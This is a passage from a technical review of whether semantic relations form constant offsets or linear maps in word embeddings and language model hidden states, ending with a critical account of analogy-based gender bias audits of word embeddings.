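| Encyclopaedic | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Lexicographic | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

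Encyclopaedic offsets are more concentrated than derivational ones, but most of that concentration remains when the word pairs are shuffled. Inflectional offsets lose more than half of their concentration, so much of it depends on the correct pairing. Fournier and colleagues also paired words from mismatched categories, such as singular nouns with past-tense verbs. When the two categories came from different types of relation, the offsets of these mismatched pairs were more concentrated than those of real pairs, except where the starting words came from inflectional relations. The OCS fell to zero only when they drew both words at random, regardless of category.

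This matters for the difference in means because that direction does not depend on how the words are paired. The average of b* − b over all pairs equals the average of the b* vectors minus the average of the b vectors, and shuffling the pairs changes neither average. In the four-word example, the difference in means is (10, 0). It separates capitals from countries perfectly, but adding it to "France" gives "Beijing". A direction can therefore detect a category well but be poor at turning a member into its counterpart.

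Pairing consistency was above chance in every embedding and every type of relation, though in some cases only barely:

| Embedding | Inflectional | Derivational | Encyclopaedic | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.851 | 0.679 | 0.559 | 0.539 |
| GloVe | 0.860 | 0.710 | 0.623 | 0.550 |
| dict2vec | 0.700 | 0.630 | 0.628 | 0.534 |
| Numberbatch | 0.924 | 0.805 | 0.674 | 0.552 |
| BERT | 0.821 | 0.632 | 0.569 | 0.517 |
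| GPT-2 | 0.651 | 0.732 | 0.513 | 0.508 |

Numberbatch has the most regular offsets in all four columns, but it scores poorly on the standard analogy test, so anyone who chose an embedding by that test would have rejected it.

Diagrams of embeddings often show parallel arrows, but they can't replace these measurements, because the arrows can look parallel when the offsets are not. The diagrams reduce hundreds of dimensions to two, usually with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the vectors vary most. If countries and capitals form two separate groups, the direction from one group to the other is likely to be one of those kept, and the arrows will look parallel for that reason alone. *The Word Analogy Testing Caveat* (Schluter, 2018) raises concerns about using such diagrams as evidence.

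Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, describe the regularity among offsets of one relation as weak but real, and reject one theory of where it comes from. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) sets out a direct way to check whether the regularity carries over to hidden states, by running each word through a language model after a short prefix that makes the word's meaning clear, taking the last token's hidden state at a chosen layer, and comparing each word pair's offset with every other pair's.

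### Can distance model relational similarity at all?

So far, the word lists have determined which pairs share a relation. We can also ask people how similar two relations are and compare their answers with the offsets. *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (Chen, Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) tested the parallelogram model, a 1973 theory that treats two relations as similar if their offsets are similar, so that the four words form a parallelogram. In the original version, the offsets had to match in both direction and length.

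Chen and colleagues took word pairs from ten types of relation and had people rate, from 1 to 7, how similar the relations in two pairs were. They had 665 participants after exclusions and collected about ten ratings for each of 6,200 comparisons. They then correlated the average ratings with two measures computed from word2vec and GloVe vectors: the cosine between the pairs' offsets, which ignores length, and the distance between the offsets, which depends on both direction and length.

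Neither measure worked for every relation. The cosine did best on relations such as farmer : tractor, where one word names a person and the other their tool. It failed completely on similar words (car : auto), contrasts (old : young) and pairs in which something lacks a quality (fire : cold). Distance did better than the cosine on contrasts and missing qualities, though still poorly, and did very well on relations of place and time, such as library : book.

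The failure on synonyms is to be expected because synonymy is symmetric. If "auto" is a synonym of "car", then "car" is a synonym of "auto", and reversing the pair reverses the offset. An offset that is the same in both orders must be zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that a short offset represents similarity better than any particular direction does. They leave open whether the other failures come from the embeddings or from people using different strategies for different relations.

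Their more general objection applies to any embedding, however good. The distance and cosine between two offsets are the same in either order, but people's judgements of how similar two relations are sometimes depend on the order. People rated the similarity at 6.10 when they saw hairdresser : comb before pitcher : baseball, and at 4.84 when they saw the pairs in the opposite order. Someone who reads hairdresser : comb first may think of a person handling an object, which a baseball pitcher also does. Someone who reads pitcher : baseball first may think of a role in a game, which doesn't fit hairdresser : comb.

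Chen and colleagues tested 500 comparisons in both orders and found a significant difference in 77, whereas chance alone would produce about 25. Order does affect some comparisons, but most showed no detectable difference, so a symmetric measure may still be a fair approximation.

Distances must also obey the triangle inequality, so if A is close to B and B is close to C, A cannot be very far from C. Chen and colleagues wrote 12 sets of three word pairs to challenge this. In one set, nurse : patient resembles mother : baby because one person cares for another, and mother : baby resembles frog : tadpole because one is the parent of the other. But nurse : patient and frog : tadpole have little in common. Across the 12 sets, people rated the two good comparisons 5.44 and 5.43 on average and the bad one 2.99. The cosines in word2vec and GloVe did not differ significantly between the good and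 bad comparisons.

The evidence from the triangle inequality is weaker than it looks, because it depends on how we convert ratings into distances. Subtracting the ratings from 7 gives distances of 1.56, 1.57 and 4.01, which violate the inequality because the last is larger than the sum of the other two. But adding 1 to every distance removes the violation, and a rating scale doesn't specify which rating means zero distance. The order effects don't have this problem, because no conversion can turn one distance into two different ratings. The 12 sets also show that one word pair can stand in several relations at once, although it has only one offset. Because the sets were chosen to cause problems, we can't use them to estimate how common such cases are.

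Griffiths and other colleagues later partly defended the parallelogram in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (Liu, Marjieh et al., 2026). Earlier experiments had found that people tend to complete an analogy A : B :: C : ? with words similar to C, whether or not they fit the parallelogram. The researchers suspected that people are simply better at recognising good analogies than at producing them. They gave 846 incomplete analogies to six language models and asked people to rate a large sample of the models' and humans' answers.

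People rated the answers of five of the six models slightly higher than the human answers, by up to 0.18 points on the seven-point scale. The models' advantage was larger where their answers produced offsets that were more parallel in GloVe. It was not larger where their answers were more similar to C, and if anything it was smaller. When Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answers, the models' overall advantage disappeared, but answers whose offsets were more parallel still tended to get better ratings.

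The parallelogram was less successful at predicting the answers people and models gave. Ranking the whole vocabulary by similarity to C placed those answers higher on average than the parallelogram did. Liu and colleagues point out that a few extreme misses dominate the parallelogram's average, with 1 per cent of the human answers accounting for half of its mean rank.

They also adjusted the GloVe vectors to fit the parallelogram better, using 4,422 word pairs that did not appear in the evaluation. This raised the share of cases in which the human answer came first from 4.8 to 9.8 per cent, and the correlation between the parallelogram's prediction and people's ratings from 0.16 to 0.24. The improvement supports the idea that parallel offsets capture part of what makes an analogy good. But a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in ratings, and no adjustment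 of this kind can produce the order effects that Chen and colleagues found.

Liu and colleagues also measured the offsets inside four of the language models, at every fourth layer. How parallel the offsets were in GloVe predicted people's ratings with a standardised coefficient of 0.193. The coefficients for the models' hidden states ranged from 0.033 to 0.094 for single words and were weaker when the words appeared within the full analogy. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models' better answers do not necessarily come from more regular offsets inside the models.

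## Which relations become constant offsets, and do they in large language models?

A relation becomes a constant offset if going from the first word of a pair to the second changes each nearby word's frequency by the same factor in every pair. Real relations meet this condition only roughly. In large language models, some offsets become much more regular when researchers filter the hidden states for meaning or spelling. Other relations fit a more flexible linear map that is not an offset.

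### From word counts to offsets

Skip-gram is not trained on analogies, so any regularity in its offsets has to come from the text. It learns two vectors for each word, the embedding and a context vector that represents the word when it appears near another word. In the most common version, training contrasts each real neighbour with k randomly drawn words, where k is usually between 5 and 20.

Allen (2022), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation*, builds on a result that Levy and Goldberg proved in another paper from 2014. If training fully succeeds, the dot product of a word's embedding w and a context vector c is

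w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k.

PMI stands for pointwise mutual information, which compares how often c appears near w with how often c appears overall:

PMI(w, c) = log [p(c | w) / p(c)].

It is zero if c is as common near w as anywhere else, positive if c is more common there, and negative if c is rarer. If we subtract the equation for a word a from the one for a*, log k and p(c) cancel:

(a* − a) · c = log [p(c | a*) / p(c | a)].

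The offset therefore records, for every context word, how many times more often it appears near a* than near a. Two offsets a* − a and b* − b can be equal only if they have the same dot product with every context vector, which means that

p(c | a*) / p(c | a) = p(c | b*) / p(c | b) for every c.

The table gives invented frequencies per 10,000 nearby words.

| Context word | man | woman | woman ÷ man | king | queen | queen ÷ king |
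|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| she | 20 | 160 | 8 | 10 | 80 | 8 |
| crown | 2 | 2 | 1 | 60 | 60 | 1 |
| album | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 20 | 10 |

"Crown" is far more common near the royal words, but its ratio within each pair is 1, so it doesn't make the offsets differ. "She" has a ratio of 8 in both pairs. If these were the only two context words, the offsets would be identical. "Album" makes them differ because Queen is also a rock band.

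If each context word has its own axis, then using natural logarithms, woman − man is (2.08, 0, 0) and queen − king is (2.08, 0, 2.30). One stray context word has lowered their cosine from 1 to 0.67. Real text has many thousands of context words, and each can cause a similar mismatch, so it is not surprising that real offsets are far from parallel.

Besides mismatched ratios, training also introduces error. Allen points out that the equation for w · c can hold exactly only if the vectors have at least as many dimensions as the rank of the full table of PMI values. That rank is typically the size of the vocabulary, over 100,000, while embeddings have 100 to 1,000 dimensions, so the dot products are approximations. The size of the error depends on the number of dimensions, how training penalises errors, and how much weight it gives each pair of words.

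### Why the ratios match at all

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Karkada and colleagues, 2025) explains how real language could at least roughly satisfy this condition, which seems too strict because it applies to every context word. In the paper's model, a word is a list of yes/no attributes, such as feminine or royal. Each attribute multiplies the chance of finding a given context word near that word by its own factor, regardless of the other attributes on the list. "Woman" and "man" differ in one attribute, and "queen" and "king" differ in the same one. Any context word's chance of appearing near "woman", divided by its chance of appearing near "man", therefore exactly equals the same ratio for "queen" and "king".

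The logarithm in PMI turns multiplication into addition. In the table above, the frequency of "she" rises by 140 from "man" to "woman" and by 70 from "king" to "queen", though both increases are eightfold. Embeddings built from raw frequencies would therefore give the two pairs different offsets. Korchinski and colleagues prove that PMI gives exact analogies in their model once the embedding has enough dimensions for all the attributes. Without the logarithm, near-perfect analogies require the attributes to have weak effects of similar strength and the embedding to have few dimensions. The version with the logarithm also did better on Wikipedia text.

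The model also explains an earlier finding that analogies still work after researchers delete every case in which the two words of a pair, such as "king" and "queen", appear near each other. With eight attributes, the model has 256 possible words, and this deletion affects only one of the 256 co-occurrence values that determine each word's vector. Korchinski and colleagues repeated the deletion with Wikipedia counts and found that accuracy fell very little. The offset from "king" to "queen" evidently comes from the words around each of them, not from the two appearing together.

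Analogies in the model also persisted despite random noise and the removal of 85 per cent of its words. But with noise, adding dimensions eventually made the analogies worse, because the extra dimensions mostly captured the noise. Having fewer dimensions than words in the vocabulary can therefore help when there is noise.

The model assumes that attributes act independently, so we can't use it to learn how many real attributes do. Korchinski and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out words with several meanings, such as "bank", and attributes arranged in hierarchies. The low cosines in the previous section suggest that independence is a loose approximation even for plurals and verb endings.

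### Relations that cannot be one offset

A relation that maps many words to one can't have an exactly constant offset, whatever the training text. Tulsa and Norman, for example, have different vectors, so adding the same offset to both can't give Oklahoma's vector each time. Their offsets to Oklahoma differ by exactly the difference between the two city vectors, so they can still be nearly parallel if those vectors are close together compared with their distance from the state's.

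Opposites fail for the same reason as synonyms: the relation is symmetric, so a constant offset would have to be zero.

A matrix can handle both cases. Suppose the first number in a city's vector represents its state and the second distinguishes it from other cities in that state, so that Tulsa is (3, 1) and Norman is (3, −2). A matrix that keeps the first number and deletes the second sends both to (3, 0). For opposites, a matrix that multiplies by −1 turns a temperature of 2 into −2 and back. A relation can therefore be linear without being an offset. A model can also have a good direction for temperature, running from cold words to hot ones, even though "is the opposite of" has no offset.

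### Offsets in Llama-2

A language model's hidden state for a word contains information besides the word's meaning, such as its spelling and capitalization. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* tests whether this other information obscures regular offsets in Llama-2-7b. It uses attention heads, the parts of a layer that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Some, called concept induction heads, copy a word's meaning, while others, called token induction heads, copy its exact tokens.

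Each attention head multiplies what it copies by a fixed matrix. The researchers added up the matrices of the 80 strongest concept induction heads and multiplied the hidden states by the result, which should bring out meaning. They did the same with the 80 strongest token induction heads to bring out spelling. For capital cities, they put "She travelled to" before each word and checked whether the nearest neighbour of Athens − Greece + China was "Beijing".

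In the main comparison, nearest-neighbour accuracy rose from 47 per cent with raw hidden states to 80 per cent after the concept transformation. For capitals, the arithmetic was as accurate as prompting Llama-2 with five solved examples. The token transformation worked better for changes in spelling, such as "code" to "coding". Either transformation worked for plural nouns, but only the token transformation worked for verb forms such as "search" to "searches".

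These percentages are not comparable with those from tests on a full vocabulary, because the only candidates were the words in each task. Mikolov's list of common capitals has 23 pairs, so a correct answer such as "Beijing" was one of only 46 city and country names, and random guessing would be right about 2 per cent of the time. The test was harder than the standard one in that the input words remained among the candidates. For present participles, where accuracy was disappointing, the wrong answer was often one of those input words, as in Linzen's literal test.

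The arithmetic also failed on many-to-one relations, such as a word and its first letter, and on opposites. The researchers attribute the failure on opposites to symmetry, which explains pairs like "wish" and "regret", where either word could come first. Symmetry is a less convincing explanation for "likely" and "unlikely", because the benchmark always puts the word with the negative prefix second, and adding a prefix is not symmetric.

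Two other results limit what we can attribute to the selected heads. For adverbs, comparatives and superlatives, they did no better than the sum of all the model's heads. Accuracy also depended on the wording before each word. It was much lower for currencies without the phrase "You will have to pay in", possibly because a word like "real" is hard to recognise as money on its own. However, the researchers could reduce the transformation from 4,096 dimensions to 256 without losing accuracy on the tasks they checked, so the regular offsets occupy a fairly small part of the space.

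### Which inner product should we use?

Multiplying every hidden state by a matrix L amounts to measuring the original hidden states with a different inner product, the rule that defines lengths and angles. The ordinary dot product of x and y is xᵀy, while the dot product of Lx and Ly is xᵀ(LᵀL)y. The same hidden states can therefore have irregular offsets under one inner product and regular ones under another.

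Park and colleagues show that training does not determine which one is right, at least at the model's last step, where the model scores each possible next word by the dot product of the final hidden state with that word's output vector. Suppose the output vectors differ by (1, 0) from male to female and by (0, 1) from English to French, and the final hidden state is (2, 3). The dot products of the hidden state with these two offsets are 2 and 3. Now suppose every output vector changes from (x, y) to (x + y, y) and every final hidden state changes from (x, y) to (x, y − x).

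| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Male-to-female offset | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| English-to-French offset | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Final hidden state | (2, 3) | (2, 1) |
| Hidden state · male-to-female | 2 | 2 |
| Hidden state · English-to-French | 3 | 3 |
| Cosine between the two offsets | 0 | 0.71 |

The two versions assign the same probability to every next word, so training does not favor either one. But the directions for gender and language are at right angles in one version and 45 degrees apart in the other.

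Park and colleagues propose using a causal inner product, which puts any two concepts at right angles if they can vary independently. Gender and language can vary independently, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. English-to-French and English-to-Russian cannot, because both specify the language of the same word.

Finding the inner product by listing thousands of concepts would be impractical, so they assume that a word drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary has uncorrelated readings for two such concepts. The inverse of the output vectors' covariance matrix gives an inner product that fits this assumption. It shrinks directions in which the output vectors vary a lot and stretches those in which they vary little. It also gives the same angles in both versions of the example, because the covariance changes along with the output vectors and exactly compensates for their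 change.

This solves the problem of equivalent versions, but its assumption is questionable. A model's vocabulary includes punctuation and fragments of words, whose gender or language is unclear. Giving them the same weight as common words may distort the covariance. The theory also assumes that a causal inner product exists, and someone still has to judge which concepts can vary freely.

The right angles are weak evidence for the theory, because the inner product is designed to produce them and most unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are close to right angles anyway. A fair test would compare the angles between directions for freely varying concepts with the angles between directions computed from randomly paired words. The same inner product also may not suit earlier layers.

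A change of coordinates can affect readings as well as cosines. A linear probe's weights can be adjusted to compensate, so that its readings stay the same. But a difference in means changes with the hidden states it is computed from, and its ordinary dot product with a new hidden state generally changes too. The same texts can therefore rank differently along a difference in means in two models with identical outputs.

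### Relations as linear maps

Several studies from 2026 test the more flexible kind of linear relation, in which a matrix acts on the subject as well as a constant being added:

o ≈ W s + b.

Here s is the hidden state for a subject such as "France", and o is the final hidden state from which the model produces its answer, such as "Paris". A constant offset is the special case in which W leaves s unchanged.

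Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, estimated such maps for 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, an open model. For each relation they took eight example subjects, calculated how small changes in s would change o, and averaged the results to get W and b. They also tuned a factor that strengthens the effect of W. The map gave the same answer as the model, true or not, 87.5 per cent of the time for countries' capitals and 7.5 per cent of the time for people's fathers.

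To explain the difference, they looked at what the model associates with each subject before it is asked about a relation. They took a linear approximation of the model's response to the neutral prompt "[subject] is known for" and recorded how highly the approximation ranked the answer. Across the 28 relations, these rankings had a correlation of 0.74 with how well the maps agreed. For example, a country's name readily evokes its capital, but few people are known for who their father is. The result varies by model. In GPT-J the correlation was only 0.43, and in Qwen3 8B the simple logit lens predicted agreement better than this method did.

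Many-to-one relations tended to score higher than this method predicted. When there are only a few possible answers, a map can often produce the right one with little information about the subject. Scoring only the first token of an answer can inflate the results further. When asked where someone studied, OLMo began its answer with the token "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map that always returned "University" would match OLMo 59 per cent of the time.

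Rohweder and colleagues also separated the constant b from the subject term W s. For 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, they combined the constant from one relation (capital or largest city) with the subject term from the other. They did the same for athletes' sports and playing positions. The table shows how many correct answers each combination gave.

| Relation of the constant | Subjects | With its own subject term | With the other relation's subject term | Constant alone |
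|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Playing position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 7 |
| Sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 6 |

Most answers stayed the same after the exchange, which suggests that the constant largely determines which relation the map computes, while the subject term supplies information about the country or athlete. In that sense, the model has something like a constant offset for each relation, but the offset works only after a matrix has transformed the subject. The experiment covers only two pairs of closely related relations, and less similar relations may not be able to share a subject term.

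A subject's hidden state could supply answers to many relations if it is a sum of vectors, one for each answer. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, found this in small one-layer models trained on random facts. A person's vector was approximately the sum of vectors for their birthplace, occupation and other attributes, and the rest of the model selected the one needed to answer the question. If large language models worked this way, changing a physicist into a painter would add the same vector for every person, which is what a concept direction requires.

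The evidence from five full-sized language models is less complete. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear maps from a subject's hidden state to the output vector of the answer's first token. They scored each answer by its rank, as Finley and colleagues did, so a perfect average would be 1. At the best layer, the average was 0.69 for facts about people and 0.44 for facts about films. They also tested three models on facts from Wikipedia that the models answered correctly. The maps ranked the correct token first in 53 to 55 per cent of cases, against 14 to 18 per cent for always guessing the most common answer, so the hidden states clearly contain information about the answers.

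Auditors more often want to classify whole sentences. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026), Valer, Gresele and colleagues tested whether a sentence's hidden state linearly predicts how the model would answer a question about that sentence. They trained linear probes to reproduce the model's answer probabilities and measured how well the probes matched its most likely answers using the F1 score, where 1 is a perfect match. For questions about tense and truth, the score was about 0.9 or higher in both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. For questions about the sentence's language, it was 0.98 in Llama but 0.62 in Gemma.

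Llama did slightly worse at telling opinions from facts than a rule that always gives the most common label, yet the probe matched Llama's answers with a score of 0.88. A probe trained in this way can therefore predict the model's answers even when they are wrong. Valer and colleagues also tried estimating maps from a few examples, as Rohweder and colleagues did, but these maps came close to the trained probes only for truth. A relation can thus appear nonlinear because of the method used to estimate the map.

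Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, trained probes to identify which relation a text expresses. The probes' accuracy correlated with how specific the relation is, how connected the entities are, and how widely the signal is spread across attention heads. No single property seems to determine which relations are linear.

### Does the architecture make concepts linear?

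Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that the design of language models makes linear structure necessary. Attention heads and the final output step both multiply hidden states by matrices. If a fixed weighted sum of a hidden state's numbers gives the value of some feature in every context, then two hidden states with the same value can differ only in ways that the sum ignores. Everything the sum uses therefore lies along one direction, whatever the context.

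The conclusion follows, but the argument applies only to features that a linear step can recover, because Saurez and colleagues include this in their definition of a "communicable" feature. The argument doesn't establish whether deception, for example, is such a feature. Every layer also contains a small nonlinear network, called an MLP, and a feature that only these networks use doesn't have to lie along a direction.

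Saurez and colleagues also claim that a word supplies the direction for its own concept, so the hidden state for "France" should be proportional to the direction for France in "the country of the Eiffel Tower". They tested this in Llama-3-8B on four sets of categories, including countries and emotions. In 86 to 98 per cent of attention heads, category names were more similar to descriptions of their own category than to descriptions of others. This supports a connection between names and descriptions, but it doesn't show that they are proportional, which is a much stronger property.

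In their most informative experiment, they replaced the linear output step of a small model with an MLP and trained the model on division modulo 97, a kind of arithmetic with remainders. The model reached about 95 per cent accuracy, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached about 20 per cent. In some training runs, the model happened to arrange the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe also succeeded. In the other runs, the hidden states contained the answer in a form that the MLP could use but a linear probe mostly could not.

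## What happened when analogies were used to audit word embeddings for bias?

The audits began in 2016 and were the first large attempt to use concept directions to look for a hidden property. Their best-known result, "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker", was weak evidence of bias because the test could not return "computer programmer" as its answer. Other measures did show gender stereotypes in the same embeddings, and many of these associations remained after researchers removed the gender direction.

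### Building a gender direction

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied word2vec vectors trained on Google News and scaled to length 1. They took ten pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, such as she–he, woman–man, daughter–son and Mary–John, and calculated the offset of each pair. They then used principal component analysis to find the single direction, which they called g, that accounts for most of the variation in these offsets.

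They combined ten word pairs because a single word can have several meanings. "Man", for example, can mean people in general or be a verb. To check the pairs, they asked crowdworkers for words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and for words that carry a stereotype, such as "sewing". They then guessed each word's gender from which member of a pair it was closer to. Depending on the pair and the list, these guesses were right for 75 to 93 per cent of the words.

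Readings for occupations along she − he also matched people's stereotypes to some extent. Their rank correlation with crowdworkers' stereotype ratings was 0.51. "Nurse" and "receptionist" were near the female end, and "skipper" and "architect" near the male end. Readings from GloVe vectors, trained on different text, ranked the occupations similarly, with a correlation of 0.81.

Over 327 occupations, the average absolute cosine with g was 0.08, compared with about 0.05 for two random directions in 300 dimensions. By itself, this average is weak evidence that g has something to do with gender. The agreement with human ratings is better evidence.

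### Why the answer could not be "doctor"

Bolukbasi and colleagues also searched for pairs of words x and y that complete "she is to x as he is to y". Their program scored each pair by

cos(she − he, x − y), if the distance between x and y is at most 1,

and gave all other pairs a score of zero. For vectors of length 1, the limit means that x and y must have a cosine of at least 0.5. Without some such limit, the best partner for most words would be "her", simply because it is so feminine. Ten crowdworkers judged each of the 150 highest-scoring analogies. At least half of them found 72 analogies appropriate, such as queen–king, and 29 stereotyped, such as nurse–surgeon.

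The homemaker analogy came from the standard analogy test instead, as Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) point out in *Fair is Better than Sensational*. If you ask "man is to doctor as woman is to what?", the unbiased answer is presumably "doctor", but the exclusion rule forbids it. Nissim and colleagues removed the rule and ran some well-known queries again:

| Query | Input words excluded | Input words allowed |
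|---|---|---|
| man : doctor :: woman : ? | gynecologist | doctor |
| he : doctor :: she : ? | nurse | doctor |
| man : computer programmer :: woman : ? | homemaker | computer programmer |

The right-hand column doesn't show that the embeddings are fair, because an embedding with a strong gender bias could easily pass this version of the test. As in Linzen's literal test, the answer is usually the word in the position of "doctor", whatever the relation is. The other version can never return "doctor", so neither is much use for detecting bias.

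The pair generator has a similar limitation. If x and y are both "doctor", the offset between them is zero, so the pair scores zero even when no rule excludes it. Its answers also depend on arbitrary settings. For man : doctor :: woman : ?, Nissim and colleagues got "midwife" with the original settings, "doctors" with a stricter distance limit and a smaller vocabulary, and "gynecologist" with the full vocabulary. "Gynecologist" may not be a stereotype about who becomes a doctor, since it could describe a doctor whose patients are women. Likewise, when they asked for the equivalent of "doctor" for "dog", they got "veterinarian".

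Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, explain the homemaker result by similarity. "Man" and "woman" have a cosine of 0.77, so the offset between them is short, and adding it to "computer programmer" gives a point still close to "computer programmer". "Homemaker" has a cosine of 0.50 with "computer programmer", whereas random pairs of words average 0.13. To show that gender need not be involved, Zhang and colleagues completed "man is to apple as woman is to what?" and got "apples". They then tried the man–woman offset on 550 word pairs from Mikolov's questions that have nothing to do with gender. The offset produced the expected word for 22 per cent of all the pairs and 76 per cent of the plurals.

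Bolukbasi and colleagues had noticed part of this problem. In an appendix, they explain that excluding x often yields a word very similar to x, and that the test then tends to produce the opposite analogy as well. For example, it may match men with x and women with y, and also men with y and women with x. They designed the pair generator partly for this reason. Zhang and colleagues object that the generator also favours similar words, but this criticism goes too far, because the generator still ranks the pairs within its distance limit by how parallel they are to she − he.

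Researchers' choices about what to query and report also made the results less reliable. Nissim and colleagues describe a 2019 paper by Manzini and colleagues that reported "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police" as evidence of racial bias. Manzini and colleagues had accidentally reversed the query, and their actual result was "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". They corrected the mistake in later versions, but one of those versions reported a biased answer that ranked about 7,000th on average in their own embeddings. Someone looking for bias will nearly always find a word that seems biased in a long list of candidates.

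### A faulty test is not evidence of fairness

Critics had shown that some published analogies were artefacts of the test, but this did not mean the embeddings were free of bias. Nissim and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both explicitly reject that conclusion, and Fournier and colleagues make the same distinction about analogies in general. To find out whether embeddings contain stereotypes, researchers needed measures that could show either that stereotypes were present or that they were absent.

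One was the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan and colleagues published in 2017. It compares a word's average cosine with one set of words, A, and with another set, B:

s(w) = average cos(w, a) over A − average cos(w, b) over B.

If all the vectors have length 1, this equals the dot product of w with the average of A minus the average of B, so it scores w along a difference-in-means direction. The test then checks whether one group of words, such as those about careers, has higher scores than another, such as those about family. Caliskan and colleagues found that career words were closer to male names, and that pleasant words were closer to European-American names than to African-American ones. The gender associations of occupations also correlated with the share of their workers who were women. An exclusion rule can't produce these results, because the test doesn't search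 for a nearest neighbour.

### What remained after the direction was removed

Bolukbasi and colleagues also tried to remove the bias. For every word that is not gendered by definition, they subtracted the part along g and scaled the result back to length 1. If g is (1, 0), the word (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0, 0.8) after subtraction and (0, 1) after rescaling. They then made both words in pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" equally close to every neutral word, such as "babysit".

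When they ran the pair generator again, the share of stereotyped analogies among the top 150 fell from 19 to 6 per cent. The vectors did as well as before on a standard set of analogy questions. However, every neutral word now had a gender reading of zero by construction, so that reading could no longer reveal any remaining bias.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, looked for gender bias in other ways. They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words according to the original readings, excluding words that are gendered by definition, and clustered their altered vectors into two groups without using gender labels. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and tested it on 4,000 others. For each word, they counted how many of its roughly 100 nearest neighbours had originally been male, and correlated this count with the word's own original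 reading. They repeated all these tests on a version of GloVe that other researchers had trained to concentrate gender information in a single coordinate, which users could then leave out.

| Test | word2vec, original | word2vec, direction removed | GloVe, ordinary | GloVe, gender-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match original gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
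| Correlation with neighbours' gender | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

Chance would be 50 per cent in the first two rows, so most of the information had survived. It survived because words differ in more than their reading along g. Suppose the first number in a vector represents gender and the second represents some topic, with "nurse" at (3, 2), "receptionist" at (2, 2) and "captain" at (−3, −2). Setting the first number to zero leaves "nurse" and "receptionist" together at (0, 2) and "captain" far away at (0, −2). Gonen and Goldberg write that the gender direction offers a way to measure a word's gender association but "does not determine it".

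The classifier may have distinguished topics rather than gender. The most male words in the original vectors included "rookie" and "training_camp", and the most female ones included "breastfeeding" and "diets", so sport and family may be enough to tell many of them apart. Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to keep such topics intact. But a program that sorts job applications could still disadvantage women by relying on topics associated with gender, which is the harm Gonen and Goldberg had in mind. Gonen and Goldberg also repeated three of Caliskan's association tests on the altered word2vec vectors. All three results remained statistically significant, though the one comparing science with the arts was only barely so (p = 0.047).

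### Does another pair of words give the same reading?

Zhang and colleagues also tested the gender direction itself by measuring the gender of 320 professions with each of Bolukbasi's ten word pairs. They used three scoring rules: the difference between a word's cosines with the two members of a pair, such as "she" and "he"; a projection on the pair's scaled offset; and a count of male and female neighbours. They then checked whether the ten pairs agreed on which professions were male and which female, using kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

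Agreement (kappa) was 0.45 for the cosine rule, 0.42 for the projection and 0.29 for the neighbour count. The projection classified "surgeon" as male with the she–he pair but as female with woman–man. Under either the cosine rule or the projection, only about a quarter of the professions had the same gender with all ten pairs. Small changes in spelling also affected the result. Under the cosine rule with she–he, "surgeon" was male and "surgeons" female.

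The ten offsets had an average cosine of 0.5, which is high for an embedding but still means a typical angle of 60 degrees. Two such directions can easily give conflicting readings for a word, as the two in the first section's toy model did with a cosine of 0.89. Comparing signs is a harsh test, however, because a profession with almost no gender association can change sign after a tiny change. But the sizes of the scores changed too. About two thirds of the switches from one pair to another moved a profession's score by more than one standard deviation of all words' scores.

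Zhang and colleagues also compared the signs with the expected genders of words. Average kappa was at most 0.42 for animal names such as "lioness" and below 0.2 for traits stereotypically associated with men or women, such as "assertive" and "compassionate". Kappa for the traits varied widely. The projection gave 0.44 with she–he but only 0.09 with woman–man.

Du, Fang and Nguyen reached a more favourable conclusion about word pairs in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* (2021). They trained 32 embeddings for each combination of text collection and training method, changing only the random seed. Most scores were acceptably consistent across seeds, though scores for rare words were less so. Their 23 gender pairs were also mostly consistent with each other, with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.7.

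The two studies are compatible, because alpha describes the combined score from all the pairs and rises with the number of pairs. If the scores from n pairs have equal variances and an average correlation of r, alpha is nr / (1 + (n − 1)r). With 23 pairs, an average correlation of 0.09 is enough to reach 0.7. A single pair can therefore be a poor instrument even when the average of all the pairs is acceptable, which supports Bolukbasi's decision to combine ten.

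Du and colleagues found low consistency between the three scoring rules when they compared how a word's score varied across gender pairs. The rules' scores for words were still strongly correlated, at 0.84 to 0.92, so the rules may broadly agree on which words are more male or female. Consistency also depended on the text used to train the embeddings. Scores for eight mathematical words agreed well when the text came from a Reddit forum on science but poorly when it came from one on history. The study did not test validity, so even its good results don't show that the scores measure social bias.

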